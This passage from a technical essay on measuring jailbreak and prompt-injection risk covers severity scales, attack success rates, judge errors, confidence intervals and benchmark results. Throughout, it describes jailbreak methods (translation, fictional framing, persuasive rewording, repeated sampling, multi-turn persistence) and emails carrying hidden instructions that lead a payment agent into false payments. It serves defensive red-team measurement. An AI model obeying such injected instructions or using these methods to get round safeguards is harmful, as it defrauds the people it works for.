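GLM-5.3 may be shifting the baseline in the same way. Fasano and colleagues found that it can build complete cyber exploits by itself. If attackers can already get this help from a model they can download, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in another model should score lower for capability gain than before. A lower score doesn't mean that the overall danger has fallen, because the axis measures what one jailbreak adds, and attackers are better equipped than they were.

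### CVSS and OWASP's scoring system

Anthropic compares its proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) sorts the metrics into four groups. The Base group covers qualities of the vulnerability that stay the same over time and wherever the software runs. The Threat group covers what changes over time, such as whether attackers are exploiting the vulnerability, and the Environmental group covers the circumstances of a particular user. The Supplemental group adds information without affecting the score.

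Many organisations use only the Base score, which is a poor guide to their own risk. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, from the CVSS SIG, which maintains CVSS, describes Base scores as "system-agnostic, worst-case severity" and strongly recommends adding the Threat and Environmental metrics. The CJS scale does not separate its factors in this way. Its total combines breadth, which is mostly a property of the technique, with discoverability, which can change as soon as someone posts the technique online. The scale also has no axis for the circumstances of the organisation using the model.

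Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a July 2026 commentary, treats this as a serious gap. The same jailbreak is a much bigger problem in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The commentary predicts that most organisations will skip adding their own context, because most skipped it with CVSS. It also notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores. CISA now uses a decision framework called SSVC.

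OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 when the commentary appeared. AIVSS covers more than jailbreaks, including data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), and initially focuses on the risks of AI agents. It therefore fits the payment agent better than the CJS scale does, since Anthropic excludes ordinary fraud from the scope of its cyber safeguards. Resilient Cyber supports merging the different efforts under a body such as OWASP, partly because AI companies would otherwise maintain the scale used to grade their own products. Its author is a founding member of AIVSS, so this preference is not surprising.

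The number of scales is growing. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, describes another score from 0 to 10 in *Jailbreak Evaluation*. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own CVSS-style rating, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). A red team that gives a grade should therefore name the scale, its version and who did the grading. Naming the grader matters because developers often contest the severity of jailbreaks in their own models, according to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

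### Why a severity grade is not a loss estimate

All of these scores are best treated as ordinal, meaning they rank findings without measuring the distance between them. A ranking is enough to decide which of 30 findings to fix first, or which ones justify waking someone at night. CJS-4 is worse than CJS-2, but the scale doesn't define how much worse. It would be nine times worse if each level were three times as serious as the last, and 100 times worse if each level were ten times as serious.

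For this reason, adding or averaging grades can give almost any result, depending on the arbitrary numbers assigned to the levels. Suppose one product has a single CJS-4 finding and another has three CJS-2 findings. Adding the level numbers gives 4 for the first product and 6 for the second, so the second looks worse. But if each level counts as three times as serious as the last, starting with 1 for CJS-1, the first scores 27 and the second scores 9, so the first looks worse.

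Multiplying a grade into a yearly loss also fails because the firm needs to know how many attacks will succeed in a year and what each will cost, and a CJS level contains neither number. Ease of weaponization and discoverability have some bearing on how often attacks will happen, but they aren't frequencies, and capability gain isn't an amount of money. A firm that multiplies 10 expected campaigns a year by a severity of 3 gets 30, with no unit. It could assign a dollar figure to each level, but the estimate would then come from whoever chose those figures.

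A high grade can even go with a low loss. The public prompt in the example above is CJS-4, but it might cost the firm with the payment agent nothing, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to ask an invoice-processing agent that only reads email. A prompt injection that takes a lot of work to build and works only on this agent could cost the firm $50,000 each time, and the CJS scale would not cover it.

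## Measuring an attack success rate

Unlike a severity grade, a success rate estimates how often an attack works. One test can produce several rates, depending on what the red team counts. In the payment agent's test, the red team made 50 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and each scenario had its own attack goal. Ten of the 2,000 attempts succeeded, or 0.5%. The red team obtained at least one false payment in two scenarios, which is 5% of the attack goals.

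*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports the share of responses that break the rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that most published jailbreak rates count goals instead, where each forbidden request is one goal. They also found that the definition is often ambiguous in papers and the calculation is often missing from the released code.

### From one attempt to many

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the others, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. In every other case at least one succeeds, so:

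within-k rate = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p), the within-k rate is about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400. The rate rises because the attacker has more chances, not because the system gets weaker.

The formula needs the same p for every attempt, so it can fail if the attacker learns from earlier failures or the operator starts blocking messages. It also goes wrong if someone applies it to an average. With the payment agent's overall rate of 0.5%, it predicts at least one success in 22% of scenarios after 50 attempts each, but the red team saw this in only 5%. The successes were concentrated in two scenarios. At 14% per attempt, scenario A is almost certain to succeed at least once in 50 tries, and at 6% scenario B has about a 95% chance, while the other 38 may have almost none. The analyst should therefore apply the formula to each scenario and average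 the results. (Even that average understates the danger from an attacker who can choose scenario A.)

Real systems show the same pattern. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer without added safeguards, attacks succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts. If every attempt had that same chance, success within 200 attempts would be nearly certain, but the measured rate was 78.6%. Presumably some of the attacks hardly ever worked, however often the testers repeated them.

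The measured rate also depends on when the red team stops. Suppose it had moved on from each scenario after the first success, which might have come on the 7th attempt in A and the 17th in B. It would then have recorded two successes in 1,924 attempts, or 0.1%, for the same agent. The overall rate would fall because the scenarios where the agent is most vulnerable would have received the fewest attempts.

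### A comparison of 392 responses with one

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 paper that compared two ways of jailbreaking Meta's Llama 2 13B model. The paper reported a success rate of 89% for its new method and 31% for an established one, and concluded that the new method was more effective.

The new method didn't change the request but varied the settings that control how the model chooses its words. For each request, the researchers tried 49 combinations of settings and drew eight responses from each, for a total of 392. A scoring program picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. The established method took 500 steps to search for text to add to the request, but the researchers then drew only one response to the final version. If each response has even a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time. The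 89% and the 31% therefore measure different things, and the gap between them doesn't show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of the settings by repeating the experiment with 49 responses for every combination of request and settings. The single-response rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose considerably with the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average for single responses. The best-of-49 rate still rose because a small chance of success per response can become a much larger chance of at least one success in 49 tries.

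They also tested repetition without a jailbreak. They sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, a smaller model in the same family, and drew 50 responses to each at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as harmful. In the published study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on this model, and most scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Many of the requests were also fairly harmless, and the published study counted nearly a third of them as successes on the first try. Still, most of the apparent success of sophisticated jailbreaks may have come from asking repeatedly.

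A red team can check for this by measuring a baseline without the attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* pairs each attack rate with the rate of unsafe responses to the original requests. For the payment agent, the red team would measure the baseline on supplier emails with no hidden instructions. If the agent sometimes pays the wrong amount on those too, some of the red team's successes may be ordinary mistakes, which the firm would need to fix differently.

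### How much depends on the judge

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight jailbreak methods on three open models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers, most of them at the University of Oldenburg, used 50 harmful requests and three judges:

- A keyword judge counted a response as a success if it contained none of the phrases on a list of refusals.
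- A classifier, trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, gave each response a risk score.
- A language model, Qwen3-30B, followed written instructions to check whether the response refused the request and how specific and convincing it was.

With 50 requests and three models, each method had 150 chances to succeed. These are the rates for three of the methods and the average for all eight:

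| Method | Keyword judge | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Setting the request in a fictional story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Rewording the request persuasively | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight methods | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first of the eight methods under the keyword judge and last under the language model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from one of the tested models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword judge counted those 31 as successes because they contained no refusal, although they would have helped nobody.

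The disagreement over fictional stories is harder to resolve. The classifier found no successes and the language model found 56, but nobody had labelled the responses by hand to check which was closer to the truth. The language model may have had a bias of its own, since it had also written the persuasive rewordings and that method ranked first when it was the judge. This could be a coincidence, but a red team should avoid using the same model to build attacks and score them.

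The number of attempts also changed the ranking. On one model, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64%, against 32% for the fictional story. When the story method drew five responses instead of one and the rewriting method ran one search instead of five separate ones, the story method rose to 66% and the rewriting method fell to 16%.

In another experiment, the researchers sent each of the 50 original requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times, at the default temperature of a popular program for running such models. With one try per request, none of the three judges had found a success. After 100 tries, the keyword judge counted at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% of them and the language model for 50%. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%. A single refusal was therefore poor evidence that the model would keep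 refusing.

The study tested three small models, two from 2023 and one from 2025, so its percentages don't show how a current commercial system would perform. The researchers ran the full experiment only once and did not test for statistical significance. But random variation is very unlikely to explain a gap of 93 percentage points between two judges, especially since the translated requests show how the keyword judge went wrong.

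### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can miss a real success or report a false one. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Together they determine the rate that the red team will observe on average:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

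Suppose the payment agent's red team had used a language model to judge success from the agent's transcripts, instead of checking the payment log, and that this judge had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. If the true success rate were 0.5%, the observed rate would be 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 99.5%, or about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate. In 2,000 attempts, the judge would flag nine of the ten real successes and about 20 false ones. More than two-thirds of the reported successes would be false, even though the judge would classify about 99% of attempts correctly.

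False positives outnumber missed successes here because so many attacks fail. When successes are common, missed successes outnumber false positives, and the observed rate is too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the true rate at which the bias changes direction, which is about 9% for the judge in this example. A well-defended system will usually have a lower true rate than that, so an imperfect judge will tend to make it look worse than it is.

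To correct the rate, Lee and colleagues use a formula from 1978 that epidemiologists apply to imperfect diagnostic tests:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

With the unrounded observed rate of 1.445%, this gives 0.445% ÷ 89% = 0.5%, which is the true rate. In practice, the red team has to estimate the TPR and FPR by having people label a sample of attempts and comparing their labels with the judge's. These estimates are uncertain, so Lee and colleagues calculate a confidence interval that allows for errors in both the test and the labelled sample.

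The correction works poorly when the true rate is smaller than the uncertainty in the FPR. If the FPR were 0.5% instead of 1%, the same observed rate would imply a true rate of about 1.1%. If it were 1.5%, the formula would give a negative number, which the analyst would have to report as zero. People would have to label thousands of failed attempts to tell these FPRs apart. Having someone check the 29 or so attempts that the judge flagged would take much less work and would remove the false successes directly, but it would not find the successes that the judge missed.

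The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the formula divides by a small number. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against measuring a judge's errors on one model and reusing the results for another. In a test with biology questions, doing so produced a confident conclusion that one model was worse than another when it was better. A firm that compares its agent before and after adding a safeguard could make the same mistake, since the safeguard may change the kind of response the judge reads.

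A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still produce different attack success rates for them when the true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge's mistakes are mostly false positives on one system and mostly misses on the other, the observed rates could be 60% and 46%.

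Repeated attempts increase false positives as well as real successes. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1%, if its mistakes are independent, will wrongly report at least one success in 50 attempts for about 39.5% of goals, even if no attempt works. A judge that is accurate enough for single responses may therefore be too inaccurate to measure the success rate within 50 attempts.

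A language-model judge can give different verdicts on the same response. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes asking the judge several times and counting a success only if every verdict agrees. This removes many chance false positives but misses more real successes. If a judge recognises a real success 90% of the time and its verdicts are independent, all five of five verdicts will be correct only 59% of the time. Repetition also doesn't correct consistent errors. For example, the keyword judge in the Oldenburg study would have given the same wrong verdict on the translated requests every time.

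### How much could be chance

Even with a perfect judge, another 2,000 attempts on the same agent would probably not produce exactly ten successes. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a method that, over many repeated tests, would produce a range containing the true rate at least 95% of the time. For the payment agent, the intervals are:

| Attempts | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
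|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.24% to 0.92% |
| 50 in scenario A | 7 | 14% | About 6% to 27% |
| 50 in scenario B | 3 | 6% | About 1% to 17% |
| 50 in any other scenario | 0 | 0% | 0% to about 6% |

The intervals for A and B overlap a good deal, so the firm shouldn't be too sure that A is more dangerous than B.

Many analysts use a simpler method, taking the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. This works well for large samples with many successes, but badly here. For scenario B it gives a range from −0.6% to 12.6%, although a success rate can't be negative. For a scenario with no successes in 50 attempts it gives a range from 0% to 0%, which would mean the test had proved the agent immune. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such intervals are usually too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.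 The first three intervals in the table come from an exact method called Clopper-Pearson. Bowyer and colleagues consider it overly cautious and prefer the Wilson interval, which would start at 0.27% instead of 0.24% for the full test, a difference that hardly matters for a risk decision.

A bigger problem with the interval for the full test is that it treats the 2,000 attempts as one sample, although they were 50 repetitions of each of 40 scenarios. The interval is about right for how the agent would do on the same 40 scenarios again, but the firm presumably cares about other hostile emails too. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of test items from performance on the wider population of similar items. The uncertainty is larger for the wider population, because a different selection of items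 could have given a different result.

For the payment agent, the standard error is about 2.4 times as large if the 40 scenarios are a sample from a wider population. This is because the estimate depends almost entirely on whether the sample includes a scenario like A. Testing more scenarios would reduce this uncertainty considerably, but running the same 40 scenarios 500 times each would do little. The larger standard error is valid only if the red team picked its scenarios in a way that represents the wider population.

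### What a clean result shows

The upper limit of 6% for the clean scenarios comes from the rule of three. If none of n attempts succeeds, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3/n. The rule follows from the within-k formula. The upper limit is the rate at which n clean attempts in a row would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n. With 50 attempts the limit is 3/50, or 6%. (The method behind the other intervals, which allows for error in both directions, would give about 7%.)

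Doctors use this rule when a treatment has not yet caused a particular complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says readers of a "zero events" result should also ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. A red team's client should likewise ask how reliably the judge detects successful attacks. If the judge misses one in ten successful attacks, the upper limit after 50 clean attempts rises from 6% to nearly 7%. If it misses every success of a certain kind, the rule gives no limit for that kind.

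A true success rate well below the limit can still be serious. A scenario that works 2% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of producing no successes in 50 attempts. One or more of the payment agent's 38 clean scenarios could easily have a success rate like this.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the classic argument about the limits of clean tests in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered software whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls, which was usually required to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. They asked how confident anyone could be in a program that had run for some time without failing.

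Their answer combines the test result with what the observer believed beforehand. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

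The same reasoning works for attempts. If an observer with no prior opinion sees 50 attempts fail in one of the payment agent's scenarios, the chance that the next 200 messages of that kind will all fail is 50 ÷ 250, or 20%. This is probably too pessimistic for most of the 38 scenarios, because the firm has some reason to expect a modern agent to ignore crude tricks. But that expectation comes from outside the test, and the firm should be able to explain the basis for it.

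Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence, such as a developer's good record, could fill the gap. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of success on the next one at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is only 86% after five successes. Combining a good record with a failure-free test helps, but in their view not nearly enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

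Their calculation also requires the test to resemble real use. They note that the same software can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to convert results between environments. This problem is even worse for a red team because attackers, unlike ordinary users, search for the inputs that make a program fail.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by the basic message of their earlier work but denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford. They wrote that cheaper computers had made much longer tests possible, so doubts about the mechanism that checks the results had become more important. The same applies to automated red teaming. If a program made 300,000 attempts without a reported success, the rule of three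 would put the upper limit on the attack success rate at 0.001%. After that many attempts, a sensible reader would worry less about chance than about whether the judge could recognise a success.

### The minimum a red team should record

Most of these problems are impossible to fix afterwards unless the red team kept detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the data that other researchers had saved were not sufficient for a reanalysis. The following minimum draws mainly on their recommendations and on a longer list by Nguyen and colleagues:

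| What to record | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The success criterion | A false statement, a rejected payment order and a completed payment have different rates |
| Whether the rate counts attempts or goals, and how many attempts each goal received | The same payment agent test gives 0.5% or 5% |
| When the red team stopped trying | Stopping after the first success changes the rate |
| How the red team chose its scenarios, including the ones that failed | Leaving out failures raises the rate, and a narrow choice limits what it applies to |
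| The model version, settings, instructions and safeguards | A rate may not hold after any of these changes |
| What the attackers knew, what they could access and what resources they used | A reader has to compare them with likely real attackers |
| The judge, its instructions and its error rates on human-labelled attempts | Without the error rates, nobody can correct a judged rate |
| The results without an attack, with the same number of attempts | Some failures happen anyway, and others come from repetition alone |
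| The number of attempts and successes in each scenario, with an interval | Percentages and averages hide small samples and weak spots |

The red team should also keep the individual transcripts, including failed calls and responses that the judge could not score. If the judge was a language model, someone can then rescore the same attempts with a better one. Nguyen and colleagues recommend repeating the entire test where the budget allows, because even many responses from one run do not show how much the result would vary between runs.

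If the red team has room for only one table in its report, that table should probably give the counts for each scenario. Readers can use them to calculate the agent's per-attempt rate, its within-50 rate and all the intervals above. The counts also show that one email scenario accounted for seven of the ten successes, which readers couldn't tell from the 0.5% figure alone.

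## From test results to attackers who persist and adapt

The payment agent's red team gave all 40 scenarios the same number of attempts, but a criminal has no reason to do that. Someone who discovers that scenario A works will keep using it, while someone who never thinks of it may give up after 20 failed emails. To estimate how often a campaign will succeed, the firm has to assume something about which attacks attackers will choose.

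### When successes cluster

The firm expects each campaign to have 20 messages. The table applies the within-k formula to the same test results under five assumptions about the attacker. It sets the attack success rate to zero for the 38 clean scenarios.

| Assumption | Chance that at least one of 20 messages succeeds |
|---|---|
| Every message has the same 0.5% chance | 9.5% |
| Each attacker picks one of the 40 scenarios at random and sticks to it | 4.2% |
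| One attacker in ten uses scenario A, and the rest pick at random from the other 39 | 11% |
| Half of attackers use scenario A, and the rest pick at random from the other 39 | 48% |
| Every attacker knows that scenario A works | 95% |

The 9.5% figure is wrong for every scenario in the test. An attacker who sends twenty messages succeeds at least once about 95% of the time in scenario A, about 71% in scenario B and almost never in the others. The average over all 40 scenarios is 4.2%.

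Clustering makes a random attacker less likely to succeed, but it doesn't change the firm's expected loss. The average campaign produces 0.1 false payments on either of the first two assumptions. If the successes cluster, a campaign that happens to use scenario A produces 2.8 false payments on average, unless someone stops it. The campaigns that succeed therefore cost more, which makes a very bad year more likely, and the firm set a separate limit for such a year.

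Attackers can also do better by trying many scenarios instead of sticking to one. Suppose an attacker doesn't care which false payment goes through, and sends one message from each of 20 randomly chosen scenarios. The chance of at least one success is then about 10%, more than twice the 4.2%, because this attacker is much more likely to try A or B at least once. When the money arrives, the attacker knows which email worked and can send it again or sell it to other people. A firm that starts the year near the second row of the table could therefore end it near the last one, even if the agent hasn't changed.

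Blocking scenario A would help a great deal, but it would leave scenario B and the 38 clean scenarios. By the rule of three, a clean scenario, with no successes in 50 attempts, could still have a true success rate of nearly 6%. At that rate, a campaign of 20 messages would succeed about 70% of the time. The 6% rate is an upper limit, not the most likely value. It would be very surprising if all 38 scenarios were that weak, but an attacker needs only one that is.

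Real test results can cluster just as much. In July 2026 Anthropic reported on attacks against Claude Opus 5 while it operated a computer through its graphical interface, with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, all in one scenario, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark is one of the few published tests that report how success rates rise with repeated attempts. The company built it with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. ("Indirect" means that the instructions arrive in content the agent reads.) Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. A successful attack would cause harm that is hard to undo, such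 as leaking private data, deleting files or making an unintended payment. These are the chances that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others scored between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards designed specifically against prompt injection, but the other models may have had them.

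Fable 5.1's average also combines kinds of work with different attack success rates. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model used a graphical interface, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other software tools. The payment agent uses tools to read email and call a payment service, so a manager might be tempted to copy the 0.0% into the firm's risk assessment.

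That would be a mistake for several reasons. The firm's agent has its own instructions, tools and suppliers, and scenario A may not resemble anything in the benchmark. The firm also expects 20 messages per campaign, not 15. And Fable 5.1 failed in only five of 7,124 benchmark runs across all three kinds of work. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.16%, even before allowing for the choice of scenarios.

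The benchmark's attempts also differ from those of a real campaign because they come from a fixed collection of attacks that people wrote earlier, mostly for other models. The 15th attempt does not build on what the first 14 revealed, whereas an attacker's 15th email might.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on November 9. A firm that upgrades should take its figures from the new model's system card and preferably repeat its own test.

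### How Opus 5's score more than doubled

In July, Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts, and Anthropic called it the most robust model tested. In September, it scored 4.8% on a newer version of the test. The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks for the September version.

The tested configuration had changed too. In July, Gray Swan tested Opus 5 without additional safeguards. By September, Anthropic required outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on. These programs detect dangerous requests, such as those about cyberattacks, and can pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. So some of the answers scored as Opus 5's could have come from Opus 4.8.

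Anthropic does not say how much each change contributed. For Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded about equally often whichever model answered, so the new scenarios and attacks may explain most of the increase for Opus 5 as well. But Anthropic did not publish that comparison for Opus 5.

Another of its tests shows the configuration's effect more clearly. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Its per-attempt success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. The rate against Claude Sonnet 5, which passed no requests to the older Opus 4.8, stayed at 0.3%. In September, 57% of the valid responses to requests sent to Opus 5 came from Opus 4.8, which is much more vulnerable to these attacks. Passing requests to Opus 4.8 was a safeguard against one kind of misuse, but it had apparently made the product more vulnerable to another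 kind of attack.

A firm that had written "2.0%" in its July risk statement would have had good reason to change it in September, even though nobody had announced a new version of Opus 5. Comparisons between models can be more stable. Opus 5 did better on the benchmark than Mythos 5 in July, and somewhat better in September than Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

### Why targeted models score worse

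Gray Swan collects the benchmark's attacks from public competitions, where people try to break particular models and adapt their attacks to them. It keeps the attacks that worked. A model targeted in a competition is therefore tested against some attacks designed for it, while a model released later is tested only against attacks designed for other models. For this reason, Anthropic now leaves the targeted models out of its comparison.

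This makes the comparison between untargeted models fairer, but it also means their scores measure only transfer attacks. If a competition had targeted Fable 5.1 directly, the participants would probably have found attacks that worked better against it. A criminal who practises on the model the firm uses could find such attacks in the same way.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how well attacks transfer between models by running 2,679 successful attacks from an earlier competition against 15 models. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in that competition, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. But none of the attacks that had broken the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

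If a red team develops its attacks on a weak model to save money, their failure against a stronger model is poor evidence that the stronger model is safe. Attacks developed on a strong model will probably work on weaker ones too.

### The competition behind the benchmark

Dziemian and colleagues give the full results of the earlier competition, which CAISI summarised. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. After the organisers removed duplicates, 271,588 attempts remained, of which 8,648 succeeded. The 13 models worked in 41 scenarios, four of which belonged to a preliminary round that the organisers left out of the final rates.

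The per-attempt rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. The payment agent has the same 0.5% rate, but its red team succeeded in only 5% of scenarios. The two tests are hard to compare directly because Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts and the participants chose how to distribute them.

The competition's definition of success also matters. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep the agent's final message from revealing it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those passed the second test. For Opus 4.5, fewer than a quarter did. The payment agent's firm would lose money whether or not the agent mentioned the payment afterwards, so for its purposes the published rates are too low. (An honest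 message might help it recover the money, if someone read it in time.)

In other ways the competition made things easy for the attackers. They saw the agent's conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A criminal would normally have to find this out or guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. "Upper bound" is a little strong, because a more skilled attacker with the same information could exceed these rates.

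Participants varied widely in skill, and a few had a disproportionate effect on the results. One discovery could also work in many scenarios. A single participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This is worrying for a firm with 38 clean scenarios, because all 38 results may depend on the model resisting the same trick, and one new discovery could defeat it in many of them at once.

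### What adaptive tests find

An adaptive attacker changes method in response to what the system does. Fixed collections of attacks cannot imitate this, and developers increasingly find them too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, leaving scores little room to improve. This is partly why OpenAI trained an automated attacker.

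In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including filters and special training. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero. When the team tailored attacks to each defence, using automated search and human red teamers, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

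The original studies may have reported their results accurately, but they measured how a defence performed against attacks that existed before it or made little effort to get around it. An attacker who knows about the defence can look for whatever it fails to cover. The defender has to choose a defence first, and the attacker can then study it for as long as it stays in use.

The result is strongest as evidence that a defence can be unreliable even when existing attacks fail against it. It does not mean a firm should expect 90% of real attacks to succeed, because the researchers specialise in breaking models and had time, computing power and knowledge that most fraudsters lack.

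Gray Swan's automated attacker provides a more recent example. Shade learns from its attempts, and Gray Swan trained it on the 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models before running it on newer ones. In 2026 Gray Swan built a stronger version by training it for longer and on a wider range of attacks. Anthropic published results for both versions on the same scenarios, without the probes that check incoming content for hidden instructions. These are the rates with extended thinking on:

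| Model | Older attacker, per attempt | Stronger attacker, per attempt | Scenarios broken by the stronger attacker within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 failed about once in 37 attempts against the older attacker and nine times in ten against the stronger one. It did better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much worse against the stronger one. A buyer who used the first test to choose between them could have chosen the wrong model, at least for attackers like the stronger one.

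The probes greatly reduced the stronger attacker's success rate, to 18.21% for Opus 5 and 12.80% for Fable 5.1. But the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios for Opus 5 and 36 for Fable 5.1 at least once in 200 attempts. An operator who could stop an attacker after a few tries would benefit much more from the probes than one who let the attacker continue.

Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive threat model" and regards the test as a stress test. The attacker had trained on the test scenarios, whereas a criminal usually cannot see the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt. These differences are a fair objection to using 90.93% as a forecast, but a weaker objection to comparing the two attackers, since the older one had also trained on the same 40 scenarios. Better training alone accounted for most of the increase, and there is no obvious reason to think the stronger attacker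 is the best anyone could build.

An attacker can also persist within one conversation. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, which tests AI systems for security flaws, found that jailbreaks of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% over several turns. A fraudster who emails the payment agent may get a similar chance to keep trying if the agent replies. If it never replies to unknown senders, the attacker learns less from each failure.

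For the payment agent, the firm should therefore ask its red team to spend part of the budget adapting its attacks. It could treat the 2,000 attempts as a first stage, then give the testers the transcripts and let them improve the attacks that came closest to succeeding. They could start with the six payment orders that the payment service rejected. The red team should report the second stage separately, because an average across both stages would not accurately describe either attackers who adapt or those who don't.

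### Extrapolating from a test to deployment

A test usually contains thousands of queries, while a popular system may receive billions, so rare failures that the test missed could become common. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such failures using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from only a few decades of records.

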